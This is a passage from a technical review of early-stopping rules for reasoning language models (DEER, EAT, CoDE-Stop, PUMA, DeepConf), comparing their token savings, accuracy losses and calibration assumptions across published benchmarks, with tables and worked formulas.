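| AIME 2024 | 41.7 → 49.2 (29%) | 70.0 → 76.7 (30%) | 66.7 → 70.0 (7%) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 23.7 → 31.3 (47%) | 60.1 → 57.6 (61%) | 63.1 → 64.1 (16%) |
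| Average | 64.2 → 69.2 (39%) | 82.8 → 83.7 (43%) | 82.6 → 84.0 (19%) |

Accuracy fell in two of the 15 combinations. The larger fall, 2.5 points for Qwen3-14B on GPQA-Diamond, came where DEER cut the most tokens. DEER's token savings were smallest for QwQ-32B, probably because the end-of-reasoning marker doesn't reliably stop that model. The preprint describes it continuing to reason after the marker.

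Some of the accuracy gains seem to come from the token limit. GPQA-Diamond has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%, yet R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 23.7% with full reasoning. In the preprint, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same series scored 5.6%. A score that far below chance means the model often returned no usable answer, most likely because many traces reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens first. Stopping such a trace at any point and forcing an answer will raise accuracy, even if the rule's confidence score is a poor signal. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by forcing the full-reasoning baseline to answer at the limit.

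Small models are also sensitive to the wording of the request for a trial answer. A variant called DEER-Pro uses several prompts at once, averages their scores, and subtracts the scores' average distance from that mean. If four prompts give 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.87, the mean of 0.96 would pass the threshold, but subtracting the average distance of 0.045 lowers the score to 0.915, so the model keeps reasoning. On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, DEER-Pro raised average accuracy from 69.2% to 69.7% and lowered the saving from 39% to 34%.

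### Questions lost and gained

Accuracy can change little even when many answers change. For four combinations, the preprint gives the number of questions the model would get right if DEER never turned a right answer into a wrong one. Subtracting DEER's score from that number gives the number of questions DEER lost, and subtracting the score for full reasoning gives the number it gained.

| Model and benchmark | Questions | Lost | Gained | Lost-correct risk |
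|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 500 | 24 | 31 | 4.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AMC 2023 | 40 | 4 | 9 | 10.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 25 | 26 | 12.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, AIME 2024 | 30 | 2 | 5 | 6.7% |

On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose by half a point, but DEER gave wrong answers to one in eight of the questions that full reasoning would have answered correctly. An operator keeping this lost-correct risk below 5%, the limit that Dong and colleagues used, could have accepted only the first of these results. The gains depend on full reasoning often being wrong. With a stronger model, or a baseline that always returns an answer, DEER would have fewer wrong answers to correct and might still lose as many correct ones.

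### DEER in other researchers' tests

In *When Is Thinking Enough?*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran DEER on three Qwen3 models and five benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC 2023, GPQA-Diamond and OlympiadBench.

| Model | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, DEER | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 79.3% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.4% | 83.0% | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.7% | 83.1% | 23% |

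Accuracy fell in 14 of the 15 combinations and stayed the same in the other. It also fell by 1.5 points in Kim and colleagues' run with Qwen3-32B. With Qwen3-14B on GPQA-Diamond, DEER saved 61% of tokens in its developers' test and 5% in Xiang and colleagues' test, while accuracy fell by about 3 points in both. Differences in the score formula, the prompt or the extra condition for Qwen3 could explain the gap in savings, so knowing that the threshold is 0.95 is not enough to predict how many tokens the rule will save.

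Xiang and colleagues also tested a rival rule of their own. When the model writes a word such as "Wait", the rule has it rate from 0 to 100 whether its reasoning so far is sufficient, and stops it only at a rating of 100. This saved 29% to 35% of the tokens on the same models and changed average accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.4 points. The rule doesn't need a trial answer, so it also works when the answer is long.

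DEER did not always give faster answers, even when it used fewer tokens. Xiang and colleagues measured 4.2 seconds per problem with DEER and 3.1 seconds with full reasoning on MATH-500, and 15.6 seconds with DEER and 8.3 seconds with full reasoning on AMC 2023. The DEER preprint had reported 43% to 47% lower response times, but on software without a serving engine's optimisations. Yang and colleagues propose computing trial answers in parallel while the model keeps reasoning, which should remove most of the delay.

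DEER cannot end a trace whose confidence stays low. With Qwen3-4B on AIME problems, Hosseini and colleagues found that traces ending in a right answer averaged 12,000 tokens and those ending in a wrong one more than 25,000. Much of the token use therefore comes from traces that DEER may never stop. Adding a limit of 40 reasoning steps to DEER's stopping condition reduced this waste. Hosseini and colleagues reduced it further, at the same accuracy, with a rule that also ends a trace once its confidence has been low or falling for long enough.

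### EAT: waiting for the entropy to settle

Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, avoid generating a trial answer at all. EAT stands for the entropy after the end-of-reasoning marker. At the end of each paragraph of the trace, the software appends this marker, usually followed by "The final answer:", and reads the probabilities $p_i$ for the next token without writing it. The entropy of these probabilities is

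$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 if one token has a probability of 1, 0.10 if two tokens have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and 0.69 if two tokens each have a probability of 0.5.

The rule does not compare $H$ with a threshold. It tracks how much $H$ has been moving, using a running mean $M$ and a running variance $V$ that both start at zero. After each paragraph, the software updates them in this order:

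$$M \leftarrow (1-\alpha)M + \alpha H, \qquad V \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V + \alpha (H - M)^2$$

The constant $\alpha$ is typically 0.2, which gives most of the weight to roughly the last five paragraphs. Because $V$ starts at zero, the software corrects it after $n$ paragraphs by dividing it by $1-(1-\alpha)^n$. The reasoning ends when the result falls below a threshold $\delta$. A smaller $\delta$ requires a steadier signal before stopping.

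One check takes about as much compute as generating a single token, if the software has stored its computations for the trace. Wang, McInerney and colleagues compared this entropy (EAT) with DEER's geometric-mean confidence, computed over five answer tokens, on MATH-500. Both signals worked about equally well for stopping, but EAT needed a fifth of the compute. They seem to have applied the moving-variance rule to both signals, so the result doesn't show how EAT compares with DEER as published.

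The low cost comes from looking at only one token. The entropy of a whole answer is the entropy of its first token plus the expected entropies of the later ones:

$$H(T_1,\dots,T_N) = H(T_1) + \mathbb{E}\,H(T_2 \mid T_1) + \dots + \mathbb{E}\,H(T_N \mid T_1,\dots,T_{N-1})$$

EAT measures the first term, which can be small while the others are large. In the age problem, the model's trial answers from token 256 to token 512 were 112, 119 and 109. All three begin with 1, so a model that writes numbers digit by digit could give the first token a probability near 1 while the answer was still changing. Wang, McInerney and colleagues acknowledge they cannot say whether a settled first token leads to a settled answer. They expect EAT to be less informative for long outputs such as code.

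### What EAT saves

The table shows how many tokens EAT saved at about the same accuracy. AIME 2025 here means the first of that year's two exams, which has 15 problems.

| Reasoning model | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 12% | 21% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 6% | 22% |

These savings are measured against a fixed token limit for every question, while DEER's are measured against full reasoning, so the two are not comparable. A well-chosen limit already removes much of the waste, so EAT's baseline was harder to beat. The evidence for AIME is thin because the researchers generated only one trace for each of the 15 problems, though they estimated accuracy along each trace from 128 sampled answers.

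On the GPQA-Diamond questions that the model eventually solved reliably, EAT saved 9% of the tokens in the multiple-choice version (81 questions) and 11% in an open-ended version (41 questions). Across all 198 questions, it saved none. When the model could not solve a question, the entropy kept fluctuating and the trace ran to the 10,000-token limit. On some other questions, accuracy declined as the model reasoned, and EAT stopped too late or not at all. An operator can't remove such questions in advance, so the result for all 198 is more relevant to a service that receives hard questions.

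### Borrowing a second model's probabilities

EAT can also work when the reasoning model's probabilities are hidden, because a second model can read the trace and compute its own. For R1-Distill-Llama-70B, smaller models computed the entropies used to get all the savings in the table, and one of those models has only 1.5 billion parameters.

Wang, McInerney and colleagues also tried this with a closed model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the first eight problems of AIME 2025. Qwen3-4B-Thinking computed the entropy from the streamed trace faster than new text arrived. Claude solved six problems, and the rule would have stopped it early on five of those, saving at least a minute each time. The researchers did not test more problems because each one cost $20 to $30.

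The method needs the full text of the trace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only closed model the researchers knew of that supplied it, and the summaries that Anthropic's interface now offers might omit the steps that settle the answer. The entropy also measures the smaller model's uncertainty about the answer after reading the larger model's trace. If the smaller model cannot follow an argument, its entropy may stay high after the larger one has finished, or it may settle on a conclusion that the larger one is about to reject.

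### What each rule assumes about calibration

For DEER to work, a score above 0.95 has to mean that the trial answer is very likely right, or at least that more reasoning would not improve it. The right threshold can differ between models, which is why the researchers had to change the formula for Qwen3. It can also differ between benchmarks and, because of the averaging, between answers of different lengths. In the preprint, lowering the threshold to 0.90 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500 significantly reduced accuracy, while values from 0.94 to 0.97 gave similar results. The summary of the conference version describes the whole range from 0.90 to 0.97 as stable. An operator with a new model would have to test the threshold again.

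This is harder when the trace has already stated a conclusion. The answer token tends to repeat whatever conclusion the reasoning reached, with a probability close to 1, as Yaldiz and colleagues found for finished traces. If the model writes "so the answer is 112. Wait", DEER prompts for a trial answer when the trace most strongly suggests 112, before the check that might correct it.

EAT stops when the entropy levels off, whatever its level. Adding the same amount to every entropy leaves the variance unchanged once the running mean has caught up, so a model that is always somewhat too unsure can still trigger the rule. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.001$, a model that stayed evenly divided between two first tokens from the start would stop at the 27th paragraph. DEER would not stop there unless the trial answer had enough near-certain tokens to outweigh the doubtful one. Stopping is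 right if further reasoning would not resolve the doubt, and a settled entropy is a rough sign of that.

Overconfidence can still mislead EAT. If a model gives nearly all the probability to one token regardless of what it has worked out so far, the entropy can barely vary. Entropies that alternate between 0.001 and 0.02 have a variance of about 0.00009, far below the threshold of 0.001, so the rule would treat the signal as settled even if the preferred answer changed from one paragraph to the next. Wang, McInerney and colleagues observe that a settled entropy usually coincides with a right answer. They take this as evidence that reasoning models are often well calibrated, but they do not know which part of training produces this calibration.

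## How confidence and correctness separate during reasoning

DEER and EAT both assume that a model's confidence settles at about the time its answer becomes right. Hosseini and colleagues tested this by recording the probability of the trial answer at every "Wait" in complete traces from several models. Confidence rose quickly on traces that ended in a right answer and was high long before the model finished. It fluctuated on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but its average also rose, and late in the trace the two groups had similar confidence.

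A high score is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer late in a trace than early on. Wrong traces also last more than twice as long as correct ones, so most of the traces still running at a late checkpoint will end incorrectly. Suppose 100 traces are running at an early checkpoint and 60 of them will end correctly. If the score exceeds 0.95 on 50 of those 60 and on 4 of the other 40, then 93% of the high-scoring traces will end correctly. Suppose 35 traces are still running at a later checkpoint and 5 of them will end correctly. If the score exceeds 0.95 on 4 of those 5 and on 15 of the other 30, then only 21% of the high-scoring traces will end correctly.

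*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable account of a similar signal, the average entropy of the trial answer's tokens. The researchers tracked it on 100 problems in mathematics, science, coding and logic. With Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, entropy stayed high for a while and then dropped abruptly. Trial answers were right less than 20% of the time before the drop and more than 60% of the time after it. Across three models, the drop came about a third of the way through the trace on easy problems and just past the middle on hard ones. Some of the abruptness comes from the method, because the researchers aligned the traces at their steepest fall before averaging them. An accuracy a little above 60% would also be far too low for a stopping rule that treats the model as nearly certain.

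One reason confidence can climb on wrong traces is that mistakes tend to come early. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) examined traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems and found that an early error often spreads through later steps that are coherent with one another. This would fit the lock-in that Hiremath and Hiremath proposed, but the connection is inferred from where the errors occur, not from measured confidence.

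### CoDE-Stop: giving up on unstable traces

Hosseini and colleagues designed a stopping rule, CoDE-Stop, around these patterns. It ends a trace when the trial answer looks certain or when confidence has been unstable for too long.

The first condition is a threshold that rises with the step number $k$:

$$r_k = \min\left(0.95,\; 0.90 + 0.05\,\frac{k}{2}\right)$$

The threshold is 0.925 at the first step and 0.95, the same as DEER's, from the second step onwards.

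For the second condition, the rule marks step $i$ as unstable ($v_i = 1$, otherwise 0) when

$$2c_i - c_{i-1} < 0.55$$

The left side is the confidence the model would reach at the next step if it kept changing by the same amount. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 projects to 0.50 and counts as unstable. A rise from 0.30 to 0.45 projects to 0.60 and does not, although the confidence itself is lower. The rule then adds up the unstable steps, giving more weight to early ones:

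$$D_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\left(1 + \log\frac{T_i^{\,\text{now}}}{T_i}\right), \qquad T_i^{\,\text{now}} = T_k$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens written by step $i$. An unstable step counts as 1 when it happens and gains weight as the trace goes on; for example, one at token 1,000 counts as 3.3 by token 10,000. When $D_k$ reaches a limit $\tau$, the software stops the reasoning and prompts the model for an answer, even though confidence is low.

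The limit, $\tau$, has to suit both the model and the questions. Hosseini and colleagues tuned it for each model on 40 competition problems, then scaled it by the average number of steps on each benchmark. For Qwen3-4B on AIME problems, $\tau$ is 5.3. By their approximation, a trace of average length ends early if about 18% of its steps are unstable. For the same model on GSM8K, $\tau$ is only 0.9. An unstable step always counts for at least 1, so the rule stops reasoning at the first one. Accuracy on GSM8K was still 94.6%, compared with 94.8% for full reasoning, but stopping this early would be risky on harder questions, where low confidence can mean that the model is still exploring.

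The 50 AIME traces with the highest instability scores were correct much less often than the 50 with the lowest, and they contained more repetition and more changes of answer. In one high-scoring trace, the model wrote "But let me check if" 239 times while returning to the same number, 5,694, until it ran out of tokens. The problem required that number, so the model was stuck checking a step it had already completed.

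Hosseini and colleagues report that CoDE-Stop reduces token use by 25% to 50%. They count only reasoning tokens and average the percentages across benchmarks. The table instead compares the average number of tokens per question, including those in trial answers, across AIME, MATH-500, GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond.

| Model | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, DEER | Accuracy, CoDE-Stop | Tokens saved, DEER | Tokens saved, CoDE-Stop |
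|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.4% | 77.4% | 76.9% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 79.6% | 78.1% | 38% | 43% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.0% | 64.2% | 63.3% | 16% | 22% |
| Nemotron-8B | 73.2% | 72.0% | 71.3% | 16% | 19% |

CoDE-Stop cut token use by a few more percentage points than DEER and lost slightly more accuracy. Its largest loss was with Qwen3-14B on GPQA-Diamond, where accuracy fell from 65.2% to 54.2%. DEER's accuracy fell to 56.0% there, so the confidence threshold that the two rules share probably caused most of the loss.

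### How often the first confident answer is wrong

In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) took complete traces from five models on five benchmarks, asked for a trial answer after every reasoning step, and identified the first answer whose confidence passed the 0.95 threshold. That answer was wrong 44% of the time on average across the 25 combinations of model and benchmark, and 69% of the time in the worst case, Nemotron-8B on AIME 2025.

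This is a very large calibration error, but it is not the accuracy that a stopping rule would lose. Full reasoning also fails on many of these questions, as the averages over the five models show:

| Benchmark | First confident answer wrong | Full reasoning wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 28% | 8% |
| AIME 2024 | 42% | 32% |
| AIME 2025 | 61% | 42% |
| OlympiadBench | 53% | 37% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 38% | 43% |
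| Average | 44% | 32% |

The middle column includes only questions where the score passed the threshold, which may be why its value for GPQA-Diamond is lower than the one in the last column.

Min and colleagues also found that when the model kept reasoning after a wrong confident answer, it finished correctly in 42% of cases. Multiplying the two averages suggests that stopping at the first confident answer would lose a right final answer on roughly 19% of the questions where the rule stops. The net loss would be smaller, because stopping would also keep some right answers that further reasoning would have made wrong. But a lost-correct risk anywhere near 19% is far above the 5% limit that Dong and colleagues used.

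DEER did much better than this in the same paper, with accuracy averaging only 0.6 points below full reasoning. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, 68% of the first confident trial answers were right, compared with 91% of DEER's final answers. One likely reason is that DEER checks only when the model writes "Wait", which gives it fewer chances to act on a falsely high score. Another is that DEER lets the model write a full response after the stop, where it can correct itself.

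Raising the confidence threshold did not reliably prevent stopping on a wrong answer. Min and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on OlympiadBench and GPQA-Diamond. On OlympiadBench, many of the first answers to reach the threshold were wrong, even at the strictest settings. On GPQA-Diamond, errors became rarer only at thresholds where stopping early saved few tokens.

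### When checking costs more than it saves

DEER can also fail to save tokens. In the tests by Min and colleagues, it used more tokens than full reasoning in 8 of the 25 combinations, including all five on GPQA-Diamond. They attribute this to the overhead of repeatedly asking for trial answers.

If the confidence never reaches the threshold, the model generates the trial answers in addition to its whole reasoning trace. This may happen on GPQA-Diamond, where the trial answer is a single letter, because tokens outside the four options take some of the probability and can keep the letter's score below 0.95. Min and colleagues correct for this in their rule, much as Xie and colleagues did.

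Unmet thresholds could explain the small overruns on GPQA-Diamond, which were between 1% and 17% for four of the models, but not the result for Nemotron-8B, which averaged 28,931 tokens with DEER and 7,001 without it. When Hosseini and colleagues ran DEER on the same model and benchmark, the trial answers added only 84 tokens per question, and DEER reduced total token use by 18%. Trial answers that short could not add about 22,000 tokens, even if every threshold went unmet. It seems more likely that the trial answers were very long, or that the model started reasoning again when asked for one. Min and colleagues do not report how often the threshold went unmet, so how much each explanation contributed is a guess.

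### Waiting until the reasoning repeats itself

Min and colleagues propose PUMA, a rule that checks confidence only once the reasoning has become repetitive. PUMA divides the trace into steps of about a paragraph and compares each step with the one before, using a small embedding model that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The researchers trained this model on about 700,000 examples to distinguish steps that make progress from steps that restate or recheck earlier work.

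When two neighbouring steps are similar enough, the software prompts the model for a trial answer, then does so again at the next repetitive step. The reasoning ends if the first answer had a confidence above 0.98 and the second answer is the same, with a confidence no more than 0.03 lower. Most of the models also have a fallback for loops. After 50 steps, a run of repetitive steps ends the trace if any trial answer has had a confidence of about 0.8.

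Removing parts of the rule shows that confidence still contributes. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy fell from 60.2% to 56.1% when the software checked after every step, and to 53.7% when it checked only repetitive steps but ignored confidence. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking showed the same pattern, with larger losses from ignoring confidence. Whether repetition itself makes the score more reliable is less clear. Checking after every step took more than three times as many trial answers, and fewer checks would reduce falsely high scores no matter which steps were checked. Testing a version that checked equally rarely, but at random steps, would separate the effect of repetition from the effect of fewer checks.

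PUMA saved 26% of the tokens on average, counting those used for trial answers but not the embedding model. Min and colleagues say that it preserved accuracy, and their average rises by 0.8 points. That average gives each benchmark equal weight, so the 30 problems of AIME 2024 count as much as the 675 of OlympiadBench. If every question counts equally, as in their token figure, accuracy falls by about 0.4 points, which is still a small loss for saving a quarter of the tokens. PUMA also shortened response times on all three models they timed, while DEER lengthened them.

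### Losing a right answer by continuing

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) generated eight new traces for each of 367 problems to measure how often a model abandons a right answer. In 100 of the 2,936 traces (3.4%), the model had a right answer partway through but ended with a wrong one. The count depends on how often the researchers ask the model for an answer, since more frequent checks catch more answers that were right only briefly.

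The model lost correct answers mainly at a few unstable points. The researchers took points where the current answer was right and let the model continue many times from each. It kept the right answer in 48% of continuations from the 12 points whose original trace had ended in a wrong answer, and in 98% from all other points. A stopping rule could therefore improve accuracy slightly by identifying those few points, but stopping elsewhere would prevent almost no errors.

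Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, a November audit of published stopping rules that covers five open-weight models and eight benchmarks. For each question, the model writes one full trace, and the software replays it to every rule, showing only the text up to the current checkpoint. When a rule stops, the model writes a new final answer from that point. Differences between the rules therefore come from where they stop, not from chance differences between traces.

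Because the rules stop at different points in the same trace, the researchers could take each right answer and measure what share of the later stops gave a wrong one. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate was 0.8% on AIME 2026 and 3.6% on MATH-500, but 13.3% on GPQA-Diamond. For R1-Qwen3-8B, it was 1.6% on MATH-500 and 20.6% on HaluEval, a two-choice test of spotting false statements. The high rates come partly from guessing, since a model that guesses between two options will often be right at one stop and wrong at the next by chance.

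The rules' choices could also bias this count, so Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test at randomly chosen points, drawing eight answers at each. Suppose a model gets 6, 8 and 5 of the eight right at three successive points. Its accuracy drops by 0.125 from the first point to the third and by 0.375 from the second to the third. The rise from the first to the second counts as zero, so the average drop over the three pairs is 0.17. With only eight answers per point, some drops can appear by chance even if the true accuracy never falls. The researchers therefore fitted the best curve that never decreases, simulated the drops that chance alone would produce around it, and subtracted them.

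An average drop of 1.2 percentage points remained, and the drop for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA was 3.6 points. Later stops can therefore be less accurate than earlier ones for reasons other than chance. But the effect is small and average accuracy still rose with more reasoning, so these results give little support to the idea that stopping early usually improves answers.

### The same rules on other models and tasks

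The audit ran training-free rules at their default settings, so its results show how well the rules transfer to models their developers had not tuned them for. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics and science.

| Model | No reasoning | Full reasoning | DEER | CoDE-Stop | PUMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 29.7% | 59.0% | 57.3% | 57.1% | 56.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 38.1% | 82.4% | 77.3% | 60.1% | 79.9% |
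| Qwen3.5-4B | 46.9% | 80.2% | 68.6% | 53.2% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.3% | 82.1% | 74.0% | 59.0% | 78.4% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 29.7% | 74.9% | 71.5% | 50.4% | 72.0% |

CoDE-Stop lost 22 to 27 points of accuracy on four of the five models, compared with 1.5 to 5.2 points in its developers' tests. Its instability limit is a likely cause. Hosseini and colleagues needed a limit of 5.3 for one model on AIME problems and 90.7 for another, so a limit carried over to a new model could easily end most traces too soon. PUMA lost less accuracy, but its loss also varied by model, with 15 points on Qwen3.5-4B and under 4 on the larger Qwen3.5-9B.

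Results also varied with the task. On two benchmarks of factual accuracy, DEER lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score to 46.5%, below the 52.4% the model reached without reasoning, but raised R1-Qwen3-8B's from 54.0% to 56.5%. On programming problems, it lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score by more than eight points and raised gpt-oss-20b's by almost two.

The audit also compares each rule with an ideal rule that has access to the correct answers and picks the shortest reasoning budget that produces one. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics and science, the ideal rule would reach 89.4% accuracy, seven points above full reasoning. The comparison somewhat favors the ideal rule, because it gets several attempts at each question and any lucky guess counts as correct.

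### Reasoning after a forced stop

All these rules assume that the model stops reasoning when the software inserts the end-of-reasoning marker, but it often continues in the final answer. Nguyen and colleagues searched the final answers for further markers and for words such as "wait" and "hmm". When the software stopped Qwen3.5-4B early in its trace, nearly half of the answers contained these markers or words. The share was about 20% for Gemma 4 E4B and almost zero for gpt-oss-20b. Counting words is a rough method, since a word like "actually" can also appear in an ordinary explanation.

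In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) used a stricter sign, a second end-of-reasoning marker that the model writes by itself later in its answer. With DEER, this second marker appeared on 34% of questions for QwQ-32B, 16% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and about 2% or less for two other models. It never appeared when a model had ended its reasoning unprompted. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on MATH-500, it appeared more often when DEER had cut more of the trace.

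The continued reasoning uses some of the tokens that the rule appears to save. The table compares DEER's savings in the trace alone with its savings in the trace and answer together, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | Saved in the trace | Saved in trace and answer |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 26% | 19% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 9% |

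The extra reasoning that the model does after DEER stops it also corrects some answers. Koh and colleagues suppressed much of this reasoning by making the model give more weight to the inserted marker as it wrote its answer. Among the questions on which R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had kept reasoning after the stop, accuracy fell from 92% to 80% on the 99 in MATH-500 and from 84% to 68% on the 44 in GSM8K. On the remaining questions in both benchmarks, accuracy rose by two to three points. DEER's accuracy with this model therefore depends partly on reasoning that happens after the confidence score has triggered the stop.

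## Average token confidence over a whole trace

DEER and its successors follow one trace and prompt the model for trial answers along the way. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DeepConf, which uses the model's confidence in each token instead of trial answers. It samples many traces for the same question and drops or halts those with low confidence.

DeepConf builds on majority voting, in which the model attempts a question many times and the most common answer is selected. Voting raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 68% with a single trace to 82% with 512 traces, but it took 277 million tokens for 30 problems, or about 18,000 per trace.

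### From token confidence to a score for the trace

At each position $i$, DeepConf takes the $k$ most likely next tokens, with $k = 20$, and averages their log-probabilities. Token confidence is this average with the sign reversed:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P_i(j)$$

$C_i$ is high when the model is confident, even though a negative log-probability is large when a probability is small, because 19 of the 20 candidates are not the model's top choice. If the distribution is sharply peaked, those 19 have tiny probabilities and their logarithms are very negative, so $C_i$ is high. If the model spreads its probability over many candidates, $C_i$ is low.

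Because the runners-up dominate the average, the score says little about how sure the model is of its first choice. Here are some made-up distributions:

| Probabilities of the 20 candidates | Token confidence |
|---|---|
| One at 0.99, one at 0.01, the rest at 0.00000001 | 16.8 |
| Two at 0.50, the rest at 0.00000001 | 16.6 |
| One at 0.99, the rest sharing 0.01 equally | 7.2 |
| All at 0.05 | 3.0 |

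Token confidence mostly measures how completely the model has ruled out alternative tokens. An even split between two tokens scores almost as high as near-certainty in one, and far higher than a 99% probability on one token with the remaining 1% spread over many others.

An average over the whole trace could hide a short stretch where the reasoning broke down, and the software can't compute it until the trace is finished. DeepConf instead averages over a sliding window of the last $n = 2{,}048$ tokens and scores the trace by its lowest window:

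$$G_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=i-n+1}^{i} C_t, \qquad S = \min_i G_i$$

Each finished trace then votes for its answer with a weight equal to its score. Weighting alone changes the result very little, because traces for the same question have similar scores. For example, four traces with a score of 15 still outvote three with a score of 19, by 60 to 57. Fu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 83.0% for both the plain and the weighted vote over 23 combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy rose to 84.4% when only the 10% of traces with the highest scores were counted.

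### Halting traces while they run

The version that saves tokens works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 complete warm-up traces for the question, and the software computes the lowest window of each.
2. The software sets a threshold from these scores. DeepConf-low uses the 90th percentile, which only about the top 10% of traces would pass, and DeepConf-high uses the 10th percentile, which about 90% would pass.
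3. The model writes further traces. The software halts any trace whose current window falls below the threshold, and that trace gets no vote.
4. Sampling ends when one answer holds 95% of the vote weight, or after 512 traces.

Average token confidence is not a probability, so it cannot be calibrated in the usual sense. It doesn't need to be, because the threshold comes from the same model's traces on the same question. If a model has low confidence on all physics questions, its threshold for a physics question will be lower too.

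The rule depends on right traces scoring higher than wrong ones on the same question. Unlike DEER, DeepConf stops a trace when confidence is low, so underconfidence makes it lose good traces. One low-confidence stretch is enough to remove a trace, even if the model would have gone on to answer correctly. Suppose 60 of 100 traces reach the right answer and 40 reach the same wrong one. A plain vote gets the question right. If the right traces had more low-confidence stretches, and only four of them are among the ten with the highest scores, a vote among those ten gets it wrong.

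### Accuracy and tokens saved

The table compares the accuracy of a plain vote among 512 traces with that of DeepConf-low. The figures in brackets are the share of tokens saved. BRUMO and HMMT are university-run mathematics competitions for school students.

| Benchmark | R1-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 86.7 → 92.5 (78%) | 80.0 → 86.5 (61%) | 84.8 → 89.5 (67%) | 96.7 → 95.7 (80%) | 96.7 → 97.0 (80%) |
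| AIME 2025 | 82.3 → 86.4 (69%) | 82.5 → 78.1 (53%) | 80.1 → 80.2 (53%) | 95.4 → 96.1 (81%) | 97.1 → 97.9 (85%) |
| BRUMO 2025 | 93.3 → 93.3 (70%) | 81.0 → 82.7 (55%) | 93.3 → 92.4 (56%) | 87.1 → 87.8 (74%) | 83.8 → 83.4 (73%) |
| HMMT 2025 | 69.8 → 77.6 (64%) | 60.0 → 62.7 (46%) | 63.4 → 64.5 (44%) | 89.9 → 89.4 (73%) | 92.8 → 92.0 (76%) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 72.5 → 71.7 (65%) | 63.7 → 65.2 (56%) | 72.2 → 73.0 (57%) | – | – |

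Accuracy rose by 1.3 points on average but fell in 7 of the 23 combinations. More than half of the total gain came from R1-Qwen3-8B, and the two gpt-oss models gained nothing on average. The more conservative DeepConf-high saved 17% to 59% of the tokens and changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +1.6 points. Fu and colleagues averaged each figure over 64 runs, but each competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

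The paper's abstract reports up to 99.9% accuracy on AIME 2025 and up to 84.7% fewer tokens. Both figures are for gpt-oss-120b, but they come from different versions of the method. The version that scored 99.9% filters finished traces by the confidence of their last 2,048 tokens, so it saves no tokens. The version that used 84.7% fewer tokens scored 97.9%.

Much of the saving comes from ending the sampling once the answers agree, rather than from stopping individual traces early. With Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, DeepConf-high used 3% fewer tokens than the plain vote when it always sampled 512 traces, and 56% fewer when it could stop at 95% agreement. For DeepConf-low, the savings were 30% and 67%. A plain vote could also stop at 95% agreement, but Fu and colleagues compare DeepConf only with votes of fixed size, so the advantage of confidence over agreement is smaller than it appears in the table.

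DeepConf-low also tends to halt traces late. It should discard about nine in ten of the traces generated after the warm-up. If halting them saves only 30% of the tokens, the typical discarded trace had already run for about two thirds of its length.

The worst loss, 4.4 points for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, came from confidence being highest on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell as Fu and colleagues filtered this model's finished traces more strictly, from 82.7% when they kept the most confident 90% to 77.9% when they kept the most confident 10%. They name high confidence in wrong reasoning as a key limitation.

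Other researchers have found gains from filtering finished traces. In *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this filtering on four models and the same four competitions. Keeping the 10% of traces with the most confident endings raised average accuracy from 69.2% to 72.9%. But in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026), DeepConf helped a half-billion-parameter model much less than lowering the temperature did. With eight traces per question on GSM8K, DeepConf reached 33.4%, while a plain vote reached 31.6% at a temperature of 1 and 41.3% at 0.6.

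### An audit against trace length

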